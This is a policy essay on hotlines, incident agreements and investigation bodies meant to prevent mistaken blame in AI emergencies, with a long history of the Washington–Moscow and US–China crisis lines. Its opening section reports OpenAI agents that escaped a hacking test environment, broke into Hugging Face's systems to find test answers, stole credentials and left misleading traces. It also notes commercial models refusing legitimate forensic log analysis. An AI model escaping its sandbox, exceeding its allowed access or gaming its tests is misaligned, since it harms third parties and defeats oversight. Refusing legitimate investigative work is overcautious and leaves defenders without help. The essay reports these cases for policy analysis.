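# Hotlines, incident agreements and joint investigation bodies for AI emergencies

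## How an AI emergency could lead to mistaken blame

Governments that distrust each other have long used arrangements to stop an accident from turning into a conflict. Some run a hotline, which is a permanent, tested direct link for crises. Some sign an incident agreement, which sets out how forces or systems behave near each other, what signals they give and how both sides review incidents afterwards. Some also give an international body the power to investigate an attack and name whoever carried it out. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, and other governments must decide whether to build something similar. The danger in each case is mistaken blame, or misattribution, which means holding a state responsible for ordering an act it did not order.

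An incident in July 2026 shows that the source of an AI system's actions can be unclear even to the company running it. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well two of its models could hack. The models worked as agents, carrying out long series of actions on computers without a person approving each one. They got out of the closed test environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not intended this. According to OpenAI (2026), the models were looking for the answers to the test.

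The public record shows no early suspicion of any government or particular company. Hugging Face's co-founder Thomas Wolf at first thought the intruder was a person, but the behavior puzzled him. In an interview relayed in OODA Loop's *How the futuristic hack by rogue OpenAI models unfolded*, he remembered thinking, "This guy is just looking at cybersecurity data sets." A human thief would have wanted something to sell. By 16 July the company had concluded that an autonomous AI agent was at work. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face named no suspect and wrote that it did not know which model drove the agent and that it had reported the break-in to law enforcement.

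Finding the source took another four days, and OpenAI's technical report gives the sequence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert about odd activity in a test run, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. The next day OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its own investigators knew the intruder had taken them. The investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident only when they compared evidence, nine days after the break-in began. OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

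Conditions for finding the source were good because both companies have their headquarters in the United States, they cooperated, and OpenAI admitted its part within a day of learning of it. Two rival governments would have had less information to work with.

An AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system's malfunction, misuse, theft or unexpected behaviour causes or nearly causes serious harm. An AI emergency is an incident that crosses borders and needs a response from governments within hours or days. The Hugging Face break-in was an incident but not an emergency, though little separates the two. In June 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government learned of it only in September. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) reported on a workshop of AI companies,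 officials and academics that left open which kinds of model behaviour and misuse would qualify as an incident.

### What a harmed government has to find out

A government whose hospitals or power stations have just failed needs to know what happened, whether anyone intended it, and who was behind it. It may get one answer long before the others. For example, by 16 July Hugging Face could describe the break-in in some detail but did not know whose agent had carried it out.

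Investigators work out what happened from the traces an intruder leaves, but an AI agent leaves a great many, and some are misleading. Hugging Face had to sort through more than 17,000 recorded events. Rob T. Lee, a co-author of a post-mortem on the case, wrote in an article for SANS, a security training institute, that the agents had scattered their own monologues and pieces of test code among the evidence. Investigators could not tell the test code from real malware, so Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. Its analysts first asked leading commercial AI models to help read the logs, but the models refused because their safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone mounting one. The analysts then ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on their own machines and, by Hugging Face's account, did in hours what would usually take days.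 Government investigators could meet the same refusals, and would be slower if they had no suitable model ready.

Intention is harder to establish. Investigators normally infer it from the choice of target and from who stood to gain. Wolf was trying to do this when he found that the intruder made no sense. With an AI agent, this inference can be badly wrong, because the agent chooses targets that serve its task, and the task may have nothing to do with the harm. For example, agents looking for test answers took passwords and private code, much as a spy would have.

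The developer cannot always help either. OpenAI had found in early July that its agents had broken into one of its internal systems. It resumed work, believing it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). Suppose that Hugging Face had been a foreign ministry, and that Washington had asked OpenAI on 17 July whether its systems were involved. An honest answer would have been that the company knew of no connection, and Washington would have passed on this mistaken assurance in good faith.

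When people and machines act together, outsiders may never learn which of them made the decision. Shoker and colleagues give the example of a Turkish-made Kargu-2 drone in Libya. A 2021 report to the UN Security Council described it as an autonomous weapon used in combat, but specialists disputed the description. Xiao Qian, of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, thinks the same uncertainty could lead to war. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that an unintended cyber action by an AI system could easily look deliberate to the other side, and that distrustful governments may have little time or information to tell a failure from an attack.

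To find out who was behind an act, investigators have to trace it through computers and owners that may be in several countries. The host state, where an AI system runs, may differ from the state where the developer built it, and anyone can rent computers in a third country. The agents that entered Hugging Face relayed their traffic through one outside account and stored data in another, so an investigator who stopped at the nearest machine would have blamed a bystander. OpenAI counted four such accounts on four services.

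Investigators lose another source of evidence when an attacker uses an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, the numbers it acquires in training, so anyone can download and run it. In *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), Graham Webster, a China scholar at Stanford University, says that users can run these models without the developer's permission or observation. The developer then has no record of the attack to give investigators, even if it wants to help.

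Asking the accused state will not settle the matter either, since it has reason to deny the act whether or not it is guilty. A state that ordered an attack will deny it, and so will a state that did not. Even a state whose own laboratory lost control of a system may prefer silence, because an admission would expose the failure, and perhaps a secret programme, and invite claims for compensation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the difficulty exact:

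odds after the denial = odds before × (chance of a denial if guilty ÷ chance of a denial if innocent)

If officials in the harmed country think the odds are three to two that the accused state gave the order, and that state would almost certainly deny it whether guilty or innocent, its denial leaves the odds at about three to two. A denial is useful evidence only when it comes with something that a guilty state would find hard to supply.

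### Four sources that look alike from outside

The same damage can come from a state's order, a criminal's misuse of a model, a stolen model, or loss of control.

| Source | Who intended the harm | Who may hold the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A state's order | The state that gave the order | That state's own agencies |
| A criminal's misuse | The criminal | The company hosting the model; for an open-weight model, perhaps only the criminal |
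| A stolen model | The thief, or whoever the thief works for | The developer, if it has noticed the theft |
| Loss of control | Nobody | The developer, if it has connected its records with the harm |

A state can order an attack that uses another country's technology. In November 2025 the American company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against roughly 30 targets. The model carried out 80 to 90 percent of the operation, according to State of AI. A victim who identified only the model would have suspected the United States instead of China.

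Criminals can create the opposite error. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, speaking in the same conversation as Webster, expected criminals to eventually use openly available Chinese models to harm Americans, and thought Americans might then get angry at the Chinese models. Nonzero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem* describes a more serious scenario, in which a non-state group uses an American model to take down part of the US power grid. Commentators hostile to China offer circumstantial evidence against Beijing, a president orders a strike on Chinese power grids in return, and China retaliates. The scenario is hypothetical, and a careful government could stop the escalation at several points. The easiest point is probably before the president acts on the circumstantial evidence, when a credible explanation from Beijing would matter most.

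When a model's weights are stolen, accurate evidence can still mislead investigators. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines, where it behaves just as it does for its developer. Anything distinctive in that behaviour leads investigators back to the developer and its home country. If the thief works for a government, a state other than the one under suspicion ordered the act.

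Loss of control is a situation in which an AI system acts outside what its developer or operator intended and they cannot promptly stop it. The Hugging Face case fits this definition because OpenAI could not stop something it did not know about. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* reserves the term for cases in which the operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse what the system does. That would exclude the Hugging Face case, since OpenAI shut its tests down soon after the alert. The broader definition is more useful to a government affected by an incident, because in the first days it cannot know whether anyone can still stop the system. Gruetzemacher (2026), who proposes a framework for responding to such events, found plenty of work on prevention but very little on what to do once a system is already running outside human control.

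Political reactions may come before investigators have told these sources apart. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* reports that some Chinese coverage presented the break-in as one more case of dangerous American AI losing control. That account was roughly accurate, but it linked the event to a country within weeks, even though no government had taken part. *Infinite Potential*, from the policy research organisation RAND, describes an exercise in which participants played the senior national security committee that advises the US president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. It found that attribution was a key need in shaping the international response. The exercise suggests that a real committee would also ask for attribution, though it cannot predict what the committee would do.

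### When an act counts as a state's own

Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, such as its army, ministries and intelligence services, and of private persons who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It is not responsible for the acts of a company or criminal merely because they operate from its territory. A state that knowingly lets others use its territory to harm another country may breach a separate duty, but that is a less serious accusation than having ordered the harm.

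### Which tool answers which question

A government can use a hotline to explain an incident to another government. It sends a notification, a message saying that an incident has happened or is under way, and the two governments can agree beforehand on a trigger, the condition that calls for such a message. Shoker and colleagues expected hotlines to help clarify "who" or "what" had caused a military escalation. But a government can only explain what it knows, and Xiao points out that most of the expertise on advanced AI is in companies and universities, not in the governments that have the authority to manage a crisis. As a modest first step, she suggests that each country designate contact points for AI emergencies in its relevant agencies. These contact points would have little information to pass on if they could not reach the developer's engineers at night.

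An incident agreement, made before anything goes wrong, helps each side recognise innocent behaviour. If both sides know how a system normally behaves and what signal it gives when it malfunctions, they can better interpret a departure from that pattern. The security scholars Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed such an agreement for autonomous military systems, especially at sea and in the air. According to Shoker and colleagues, one purpose would be to reduce doubt about how far a human intended what the machine did. Hotlines and incident agreements are both confidence-building measures, steps short of arms control that rivals take to reduce the risk of misreading each other.

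Hotlines and incident agreements cannot establish responsibility when other governments have little reason to believe the accused state. Governments then need an investigation body that others have reason to trust. Such a body may do only fact-finding, which establishes what happened without naming who was responsible, or it may also do attribution, which determines who carried out an act and on whose orders. In either case it needs a standard of proof, a rule for how sure its investigators must be before they state a finding. It also needs time. OpenAI and Hugging Face took nine days, even with both sets of records available and no government obstructing them, while a harmed government may have to choose its response on the first day.

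## Opening a direct line: the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963

A government that must choose its response within a day needs to hear from the other side within hours. In October 1962 Washington and Moscow could barely manage that. The Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba, the US Navy was blockading the island, and the two leaders were negotiating by letter. In *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, a letter of 26 October, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev (1962) offered President John F. Kennedy the outline of a settlement. A messenger took it to the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m., which was 9:43 a.m. in Washington. The White House received the text at 9:15 that evening, eleven and a half hours later. The embassy's telegram bears the time 7 p.m., so staff in Moscow took little more than two of those hours. Sending, decoding and delivering the letter of some 3,000 words took the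 rest.

Khrushchev sent a second, tougher message before Kennedy had replied to the first, and the president's advisers had to guess which one expressed Soviet policy. Both leaders eventually used the news media because diplomacy was too slow. On 28 October, Kennedy (1962) answered a Soviet broadcast in the *Department of State Telegram Conveying President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev* because the official text had not yet reached him.

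The idea of a direct line predated the Cuban missile crisis. *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* (Simon and Simon, 2017) traces it to 1958, when the strategist Thomas Schelling and Jess Gorkin, the editor of *Parade* magazine, suggested it to American officials. Both governments proposed versions of it at the Geneva disarmament talks in 1962, but Moscow would not separate its version from a much larger disarmament plan. After the crisis, the United States offered the line as a stand-alone measure. The Soviet Union accepted in April 1963, the two governments signed the agreement on 20 June, and the line opened on 30 August.

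### The memorandum and its annex

The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963, Aerospace Corporation copy) has three short paragraphs and a technical annex. It made each government responsible for the link on its own territory, for keeping it working continuously and for delivering messages promptly to its head of government. The link was for use in "time of emergency", which the agreement did not define. American negotiators had argued in December 1962 that nobody needed to list in advance every situation in which the leaders might use it.

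Under the annex, messages travelled by a telegraph cable from Washington through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki to Moscow. A radio circuit through Tangier carried the technicians' own traffic and served as the backup if the cable failed. Both circuits were open all the time and worked in both directions at once. Each government supplied the other with four sets of teleprinters, machines that type out text as it arrives, and spare parts for a year. Washington wrote in English and Moscow in Russian, and each side translated what it received.

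Neither government wanted to show the other how it protected its secrets, so they encrypted the hotline without sharing the ciphers they used elsewhere. The United States sold the Soviet Union encoding machines for the Moscow end. Each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it would send and gave them to the other's embassy in its own capital. Each also paid to rent the stretch of cable nearest to it, and they split the cost of the stretch between London and Helsinki equally.

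The annex set no timetable for tests. It left maintenance and reliability to agencies that the two governments would name, and operators have since sent each other test messages every hour. The leaders had little practice. They used the link only for New Year's greetings until June 1967, according to The Liberty Incident's *Hot Line*, a website that reproduces the declassified messages. When the first real message came in, US Defense Secretary Robert McNamara discovered that the American terminal was in the Pentagon and had the line extended to the White House. The American operators also had to ask Moscow how to address the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin. They were told "Comrade Kosygin", so President Lyndon Johnson's first message used that greeting. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador to Washington, who was at the Moscow end, later said that the Russians had wondered whether Johnson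 was mocking them. An exercise with the leaders' staff probably would have prevented both problems, which hourly tests of the cable could not have done.

### Why it carried text

The hotline was designed for written messages, although it is popularly pictured as a red telephone. Early proposals called for a telephone, but the planners decided that speech could make a crisis worse. Simon and Simon explain that the planners feared hasty decisions, emotional outbursts, clumsy phrases and mistranslation. Writing gives the sender time to reconsider the wording and the recipient time to consult others.

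Text also lets the recipient check a translation against the original, whereas an interpreter on a telephone call has one chance to get the words right. When Kosygin threatened Johnson with action in the Middle East on 10 June 1967, Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, checked the Russian original to confirm that it contained the words "including military".

The delay was small. One of Kosygin's messages on 8 June 1967 left Moscow at 12:20 p.m. Washington time and arrived at 12:23. A translator had read it aloud in English by 12:25, and Johnson had it at 12:30. The polished translation followed at 1:15. Communication was faster than in 1962 partly because the messages were short, with none in that war exceeding 500 words.

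The two governments have replaced the equipment several times. In September 1971, alongside an agreement on nuclear accidents, they signed one to add satellite circuits, which came into service in January 1978. In July 1984 they agreed to add fax so that leaders could send maps and charts, and the machines were in place by 1986. E-mail began on 1 January 2008. These dates come from *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller 2020), a survey of such links around the world.

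### The Six-Day War of 1967

Israel went to war with Egypt, Syria and Jordan on 5 June 1967. The Soviet Union armed the Arab states and the United States supported Israel, so each superpower had reason to suspect the other of joining in. At 7:59 that morning Washington received a message from Kosygin calling for an end to the fighting. It was the first substantive use of the hotline, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. The two governments exchanged twenty messages over the hotline in six days.

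On 6 June Cairo falsely alleged that aircraft from American carriers had taken part in attacks on Egypt, and Soviet media repeated charges of American involvement. In his *Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*, Johnson denied the allegation and reminded Kosygin that "you know where our carriers are". Soviet ships had been following the carriers since 2 June, and their crews could see that the carriers had stayed at least 200 miles from Egypt, Syria and Israel. When Moscow asked, the crews confirmed the American account, and Soviet media stopped repeating the charge.

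Johnson's denial was persuasive because Moscow could check it against reports from its own ships. A government accused over an AI system will rarely have this advantage, because other governments have no comparable way to observe its servers. The correction was also incomplete. Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the ships had reported, so American diplomats went on rebutting a charge that, according to Simon and Simon, Kosygin had never believed. By then seven Arab countries had broken off relations with Washington.

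Two days later Moscow could have had better grounds for the same suspicion. On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked the USS *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship off the Egyptian coast. The US Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean did not know who the attackers were, and its commander ordered two carriers to send armed aircraft to defend the ship. Any Soviet crew that saw them leave would have seen American warplanes heading towards Egypt, as Cairo had alleged. The State Department documents in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration* record the morning almost minute by minute.

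| Washington time, 8 June 1967 | Event |
|---|---|
| About 8:05 a.m. | The attack on the *Liberty* begins |
| 9:11 | The Pentagon's command centre hears of it by telephone |
| 9:39 | The fleet commander authorises pilots to use force, "including destruction", to protect the ship |
| 10:15 | A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy to explain the flight |
| 10:40 | The Sixth Fleet recalls its strike aircraft |
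| 10:45 | Israel's admission and apology reach the Pentagon |
| 11:00 | Johnson approves a hotline message; the official tells the Soviet embassy that Israel was responsible |
| 11:17 | American operators send the message, which reaches Moscow at 11:24 |
| 12:20 p.m. | Kosygin replies that he has passed the information to Egypt's president |

Johnson's message was four sentences long. He told Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the ship in error and that the carrier *Saratoga* was sending aircraft. He wrote that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight" and asked Kosygin to inform the "proper parties". This last request mattered because the explanation also had to reach Egypt, and Washington by then had no embassy in Cairo.

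Transmission took seven minutes, but more than two hours had passed since the Pentagon learned of the attack. Officials spent most of that time finding out what had happened and agreeing on what to write. The embassy had received the explanation by ordinary telephone an hour before the hotline message. The hotline's advantage was that it reached Kosygin himself. Simon and Simon conclude that he first learned of the incident from Johnson's message.

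The message was also wrong in places. The pilots had orders to defend the ship, by force if necessary, not merely to investigate. The fleet had called the aircraft back 37 minutes before the message left, though a State Department telegram mentions the recall only as of 11:25. If the pilots had reached the scene and fired on someone, Johnson's assurance would have looked like a lie. A government explaining an AI incident on the first day runs the same risk, because its officials will only partly understand the events they describe.

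Those who took part thought the exchange had worked. Walt Rostow, Johnson's national security aide, told the president that the link existed "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents". Thompson went through the messages in 1968 with Nathaniel Davis of the National Security Council staff. According to Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thompson called the *Liberty* message "a very successful use of the hot line" and said it had made a big impression on the Russians. Simon and Simon also count it as the most cooperative moment of the war. Nobody knows what Moscow would have done without the message. It had just checked and rejected one story about American aircraft, and the planes turned back before they reached the ship, so a violent Soviet reaction was perhaps unlikely. The message did remove an obvious reason for suspicion with very little effort.

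The United States also came close to making a mistake that morning. Its pilots were flying to confront an unidentified attacker near Egypt, which was an obvious suspect. The most useful warning of the day came through an ordinary military contact, when an Israeli officer called the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv to say that Israel had carried out the attack. Secretary of State Dean Rusk later told the Israeli ambassador that the speed of this notification might have avoided very serious consequences.

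### The ultimatum of 10 June

Two days later, as Israel advanced into Syria, Kosygin used the hotline to make a threat. He wrote at 8:48 a.m. on 10 June that unless the fighting stopped within hours, the Soviet Union would take its own action, which might lead to a clash and "a grave catastrophe". Richard Helms, the director of the CIA, remembered people in the White House Situation Room speaking in the lowest voices he had ever heard in such a meeting, according to Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record*. Johnson made no threat in his reply, but he ordered the Sixth Fleet to turn towards the eastern Mediterranean, knowing that Soviet submarines would report the movement.

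Johnson also passed on an Israeli assurance that the firing had stopped. Kosygin replied that it had not, and that he was in constant contact with Damascus. At about ten o'clock the under secretary of state, Nicholas Katzenbach, warned the Israeli ambassador that American credibility with the Russians would suffer if the assurance was wrong. A government relaying what an AI company has told it would be in much the same position as Johnson.

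The fighting ended that day after six hotline messages in little more than three hours. Historians disagree about how much the line helped. Miller thinks it intensified the crisis at one critical moment. Simon and Simon credit level-headed American decisions and judge the hotline a poor channel for negotiation, because its messages moved faster than the diplomacy around them. For example, a Soviet intelligence officer was instructed to sound out an American official about how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but they met too late for anything he learned to matter.

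### 1973 and 1979

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the superpowers again backed opposite sides. On 23 October Leonid Brezhnev, by then the dominant Soviet leader, used the hotline to complain to President Richard Nixon that Israel was violating the ceasefire. The next evening he sent his most serious warning, that the Soviet Union might act alone, through the Soviet ambassador in Washington. Speed had little to do with the choice of channel because, according to *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline* (Simon and Simon, 2020), ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the hotline by the late 1960s.

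Simon and Simon offer another explanation for why leaders kept using the hotline. They argue that a message on it signals that both leaders should act, for the moment, as if they trusted each other. They expect this to work when both sides see the situation as a crisis and the exchange stays private between the leaders. The theory helps explain why Kosygin's tone became more cooperative once the 1967 war began, but the evidence is thin. Simon and Simon test it on two crises, those of 1967 and 1973, which both ended peacefully, and trust did not prevent the ultimatum of 10 June 1967.

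After Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, President Jimmy Carter used the hotline to send what he called the toughest message of his presidency, as Miller recounts. The message was a rebuke, and there was no misunderstanding to clear up. It did not change Soviet policy, and the troops stayed for nine years.

### Officials on duty: the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

Leaders' letters suit rare and grave events. For everything below that level, the two governments created a pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in 1987, one in each capital, staffed day and night all year. They built these instead of the joint crisis centre that William Ury, a negotiation specialist, had proposed two years earlier. Miller describes the centres as an institution and the hotline as only a mechanism.

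The centres exchange messages in agreed formats. A notice of a missile test, for example, gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should come down. The officer on duty can quickly translate the form and see if an entry is missing. The centres also handle the notifications that arms control treaties require, so their staff process real messages even in quiet years. They therefore know what normal traffic looks like, which helps them recognise an unusual message.

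The centres supplemented the hotline but did not replace it, because duty officers cannot make promises on behalf of a president and a form has no field for an event its designers did not foresee.

In June 2013 Presidents Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin extended the arrangement to computer attacks, agreeing on separate channels for engineers, duty officers and political advisers. The two countries' computer emergency teams would exchange technical details of malicious software. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal questions and notices about cyber incidents. A secure telephone line would connect the White House cybersecurity coordinator with a senior official of Russia's Security Council.

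The best-known reported use of the hotline came before the American election of November 2016, when the Obama administration accused Moscow of interfering and warned it against doing so. Simon and Simon cite a report that Obama used the leaders' hotline, while other press accounts described a message sent through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers on 31 October. Russia denied interfering. The episode shows that the channel worked technically, but it is poor evidence of whether a hotline can prevent mistaken blame, because Washington had already decided who was responsible.

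### What can go wrong with a direct line

Most objections to hotlines start from the fact that users can send whatever they like, including threats and lies. Kosygin used the Washington–Moscow line to send an ultimatum. Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger wrote that he had sent a hotline message during the India–Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure". Simon and Simon suspect that Soviet officials drafted Kosygin's opening message of 5 June 1967 before the Six-Day War began, and meant it to buy time for the Arab armies. Miller accepts all of this but still calls the hotline an insurance policy worth having. A state can lie or threaten through an ambassador or a newspaper, but without a hotline it may have no way to explain an accident to the right person in time. This argument seems right, provided that the recipient treats a message as a claim to check.

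A line may also give false comfort. Miller cites the strategist Desmond Ball, who concluded in 1991 that the Washington–Moscow link would probably fail in a nuclear war, when the two sides would need it most. Ball recommended building a sturdier link, because the cost was trivial beside the stakes. But even a sturdy link is no help if nobody uses it. Neither side used the hotline during the three weeks of mounting tension before the 1967 war, and Beijing has left American calls on other lines unanswered. Miller also quotes a Chatham House study's warning that hotlines work only if each side believes the other wants to resolve the crisis.

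Schelling, who had promoted the hotline, worried that it would encourage haste. A leader who can reply in five minutes may feel obliged to do so before the intelligence services have reported. Simon and Simon found this problem in 1967. It would be worse in an AI incident, where the facts may take days to establish, so the senders of an early message should say clearly what they do not yet know.

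### Choices for a builder

Text is better than voice for the first message about an AI incident. The recipient can check the translation, pass the exact words to specialists and compare an account name or server address with its own records. Voice is useful afterwards, when engineers need to ask each other questions. The 2013 arrangement provided for both text and voice. If officials speak first, they should confirm in writing what they said.

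Duty officers should probably handle most of the traffic, because early reports of an AI incident will be tentative and technical. In the Hugging Face case, the decisive clue was a set of stored credentials. An officer could pass on such a clue at once, whereas a president would be unlikely to write a letter about it. The officers would need standing permission to send incomplete reports and a quick way to reach their leaders if the other government seemed to be preparing a response. Leaders would still have to give any assurance that their state had not ordered an attack, since a junior official's word on that would carry little weight.

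Several channels are harder to coordinate than one. On 6 June 1967 Johnson proposed a ceasefire with an Israeli withdrawal, and Kosygin took more than eight hours to reply. In the meantime the Soviet ambassador to the UN had accepted a ceasefire without withdrawal, which was less than Kosygin wanted. Thompson concluded that the Russians "suffered from a communications problem". But a single line can break or go unanswered, and the *Liberty* explanation was sent by embassy as well as by hotline. To make communication both resilient and consistent, designers could give each incident one reference number across all channels and settle beforehand whose message counts as the government's position.

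An AI emergency may also involve more than two governments. *Close Calls* (2022) describes CATALINK, a project to redesign nuclear hotlines with modern encryption and open-source technology, partly so that several states could use them at once. In 1967 Johnson had to rely on Kosygin to forward his explanation to Cairo. A shared line would have let him send it directly.

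## Getting the other side to answer: crisis lines between the United States and China

Kosygin answered Johnson's message about the *Liberty* within an hour, but American officials who have called Beijing in a crisis have often waited half a day or more, and sometimes never got an answer. In Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), Bonnie Glaser, a China specialist at the German Marshall Fund, attributes this to the two governments' fundamentally different ideas of what a military hotline is for, rather than to the equipment. Anyone planning a line for AI emergencies therefore has to ask why Chinese officials answer the existing ones late or not at all.

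### The existing lines

The oldest crisis line between the United States and China is a secure telephone link between the two presidents. The governments began the talks that led to it after a confrontation in the Taiwan Strait in 1996, and announced it in April 1998. President Bill Clinton said the link would make it easier to confer "at a moment's notice" (Pacific Forum, 2022).

The Defense Telephone Link connects the two defence ministries. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, but the talks dragged on until President George W. Bush raised the matter with President Hu Jintao in September 2007, according to Patterson's *Hotline to Link U.S.-Chinese Militaries*. The two sides concluded the agreement in Shanghai in February 2008. The US defence secretary, Robert Gates, made the first call in April and congratulated his Chinese counterpart on a promotion. The ministries added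 video in 2015.

To use the link, one government asks the other for a call, and officials then arrange a conversation on encrypted lines. Accounts differ on how long this takes. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, write that the caller must give 48 hours' notice. Fortune reports that the other side has 48 hours or more to respond, but that top officials can talk immediately. If Fortune is right, the link could work in an emergency whenever both governments wanted it to. Under either version, a government can comply with the agreement without responding for two days.

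In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed to add a hotline for cybercrime, which the two governments set up in 2016. Of the two countries' hotlines, this one covers the subject closest to AI incidents, but there is almost no public information about whether anyone has used it.

David Sedney, who negotiated the defence link for the Pentagon, told the Associated Press that Chinese staff picked up when Americans made test calls or offered holiday greetings. When the subject was sensitive, he said, the staff promised to check with their leaders, and then "nothing would happen".

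The link did help at least once. In the autumn of 2020, Chinese commanders feared that President Donald Trump would start a crisis with China before the American election. General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly assured his Chinese counterpart that if an attack were coming, "I'm going to call you ahead of time" (Ruhl 2024, *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*). Ruhl also points out that governments classify most crisis communications. The public record may therefore make the lines look worse than they are, since the press is more likely to report a refused call than one that quietly resolved a problem.

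### Four crises without an answer

In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Washington called it a mistake. Clinton telephoned the Chinese leader, Jiang Zemin, who refused to take the call for several days and suspended military contacts, according to Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*. An AI emergency could easily put a government in Clinton's position, where it has caused serious harm it says it never intended and the leader who most needs to hear its explanation refuses the call.

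In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American EP-3 surveillance plane over the South China Sea. The damaged plane and its crew landed on the Chinese island of Hainan. Joseph Prueher, the US ambassador in Beijing, called the Chinese foreign ministry and waited 12 hours for a response. Pacific Forum says the wait was 24 hours and quotes John Keefe, who worked at the embassy, calling it "the day of phone calls not returned". Karson and Koh say calls on the presidential hotline also went unanswered, while Pacific Forum says nobody used it. If Pacific Forum is right, the Hainan case is evidence about how Chinese ministries behave in a crisis but not about the hotline.

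Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, and China, which claims the island, treated the visit as a provocation. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and General Milley tried and failed to reach their Chinese counterparts. Beijing then suspended defence contacts. The Pentagon, quoted in Carnegie Endowment (2023), said Chinese officials "refused, cancelled, or ignored" a series of senior meetings. The two presidents agreed to restore defence contacts in November 2023.

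During that gap, on 4 February 2023, an American fighter shot down a large Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. Washington said it was a spy balloon, and Beijing said it was a civilian weather balloon. Within hours Austin asked to speak to the Chinese defence minister, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Days later his ministry said that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation. Regular military dialogue did not resume for another nine months.

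### Why Chinese officials do not answer

One explanation is that the people who could pick up the phone have no authority to say anything. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down and officials below the top have little power to decide. A junior officer who spoke to a foreign government could be accused of foreign influence, so everyone waits until the leadership settles on a position, which can take days. This explanation fits well with Sedney's account of staff who promised to check, and with an incident in March 2009, when Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, said of the phone, "It just rang." The two militaries spoke about 24 hours later.

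But lack of authority cannot explain every unanswered call. Jiang was the top leader in 1999, though he may have wanted his colleagues' agreement before speaking. In 2023 the defence ministry gave a public reason for refusing Austin's call, so someone in Beijing had evidently decided not to take it.

American officials more often say that Beijing withholds contact to gain leverage. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defence, told senators in 2023 that China closed channels to show displeasure and reopened them to show pleasure. The Carnegie Endowment adds that Beijing offers to resume contact as a "concession" in exchange for something else. The fifteen-month suspension supports this view. So does the Chinese defence minister's refusal to meet Austin in November 2024, reported in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* (Robertson, 2024). Washington sometimes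 does something similar, as when it cancelled its secretary of state's visit to Beijing over the balloon.

Another explanation is that Chinese analysts think crisis lines make risky American operations safer, and so encourage more of them. On this view, a captain who knows that a phone call can defuse tensions after a collision may sail closer to the Chinese coast. Freeman and McFarland compare such lines, as Beijing sees them, to seatbelts for people who speed. Michael Green, a former White House adviser on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* that the Chinese are wary of steps that might normalise behaviour they consider provocative.

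The evidence for this view comes mostly from Americans describing what the Chinese think. The Chinese scholars whom Freeman and McFarland name make a somewhat different argument. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the United States and the Soviet Union were militarily balanced, whereas China is weaker than the United States and so cannot be as open in building such arrangements. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University writes that Beijing "prioritizes building its retaliatory capability over reassurance and risk reduction" and keeps a high level of secrecy. These are reasons for a weaker power to say little, not claims that hotlines embolden Washington. Others in China favour the lines. The military commentator Song Zhongping said in Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) that better hotlines would help safeguard regional peace.

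All three explanations probably hold some truth, but they fit different cases. Lack of authority can explain silences of 12 or 24 hours. Silences of weeks or months need a political reason, and leverage seems a stronger one than a belief that crisis lines are dangerous in themselves. A government that believed this would have little reason to keep agreeing to new lines, as Beijing has done after several crises. Chinese commanders took Milley's call in 2020, when they feared an attack. Beijing may therefore answer a call about an AI system that threatens both countries but ignore one about an incident that only Washington wants to discuss.

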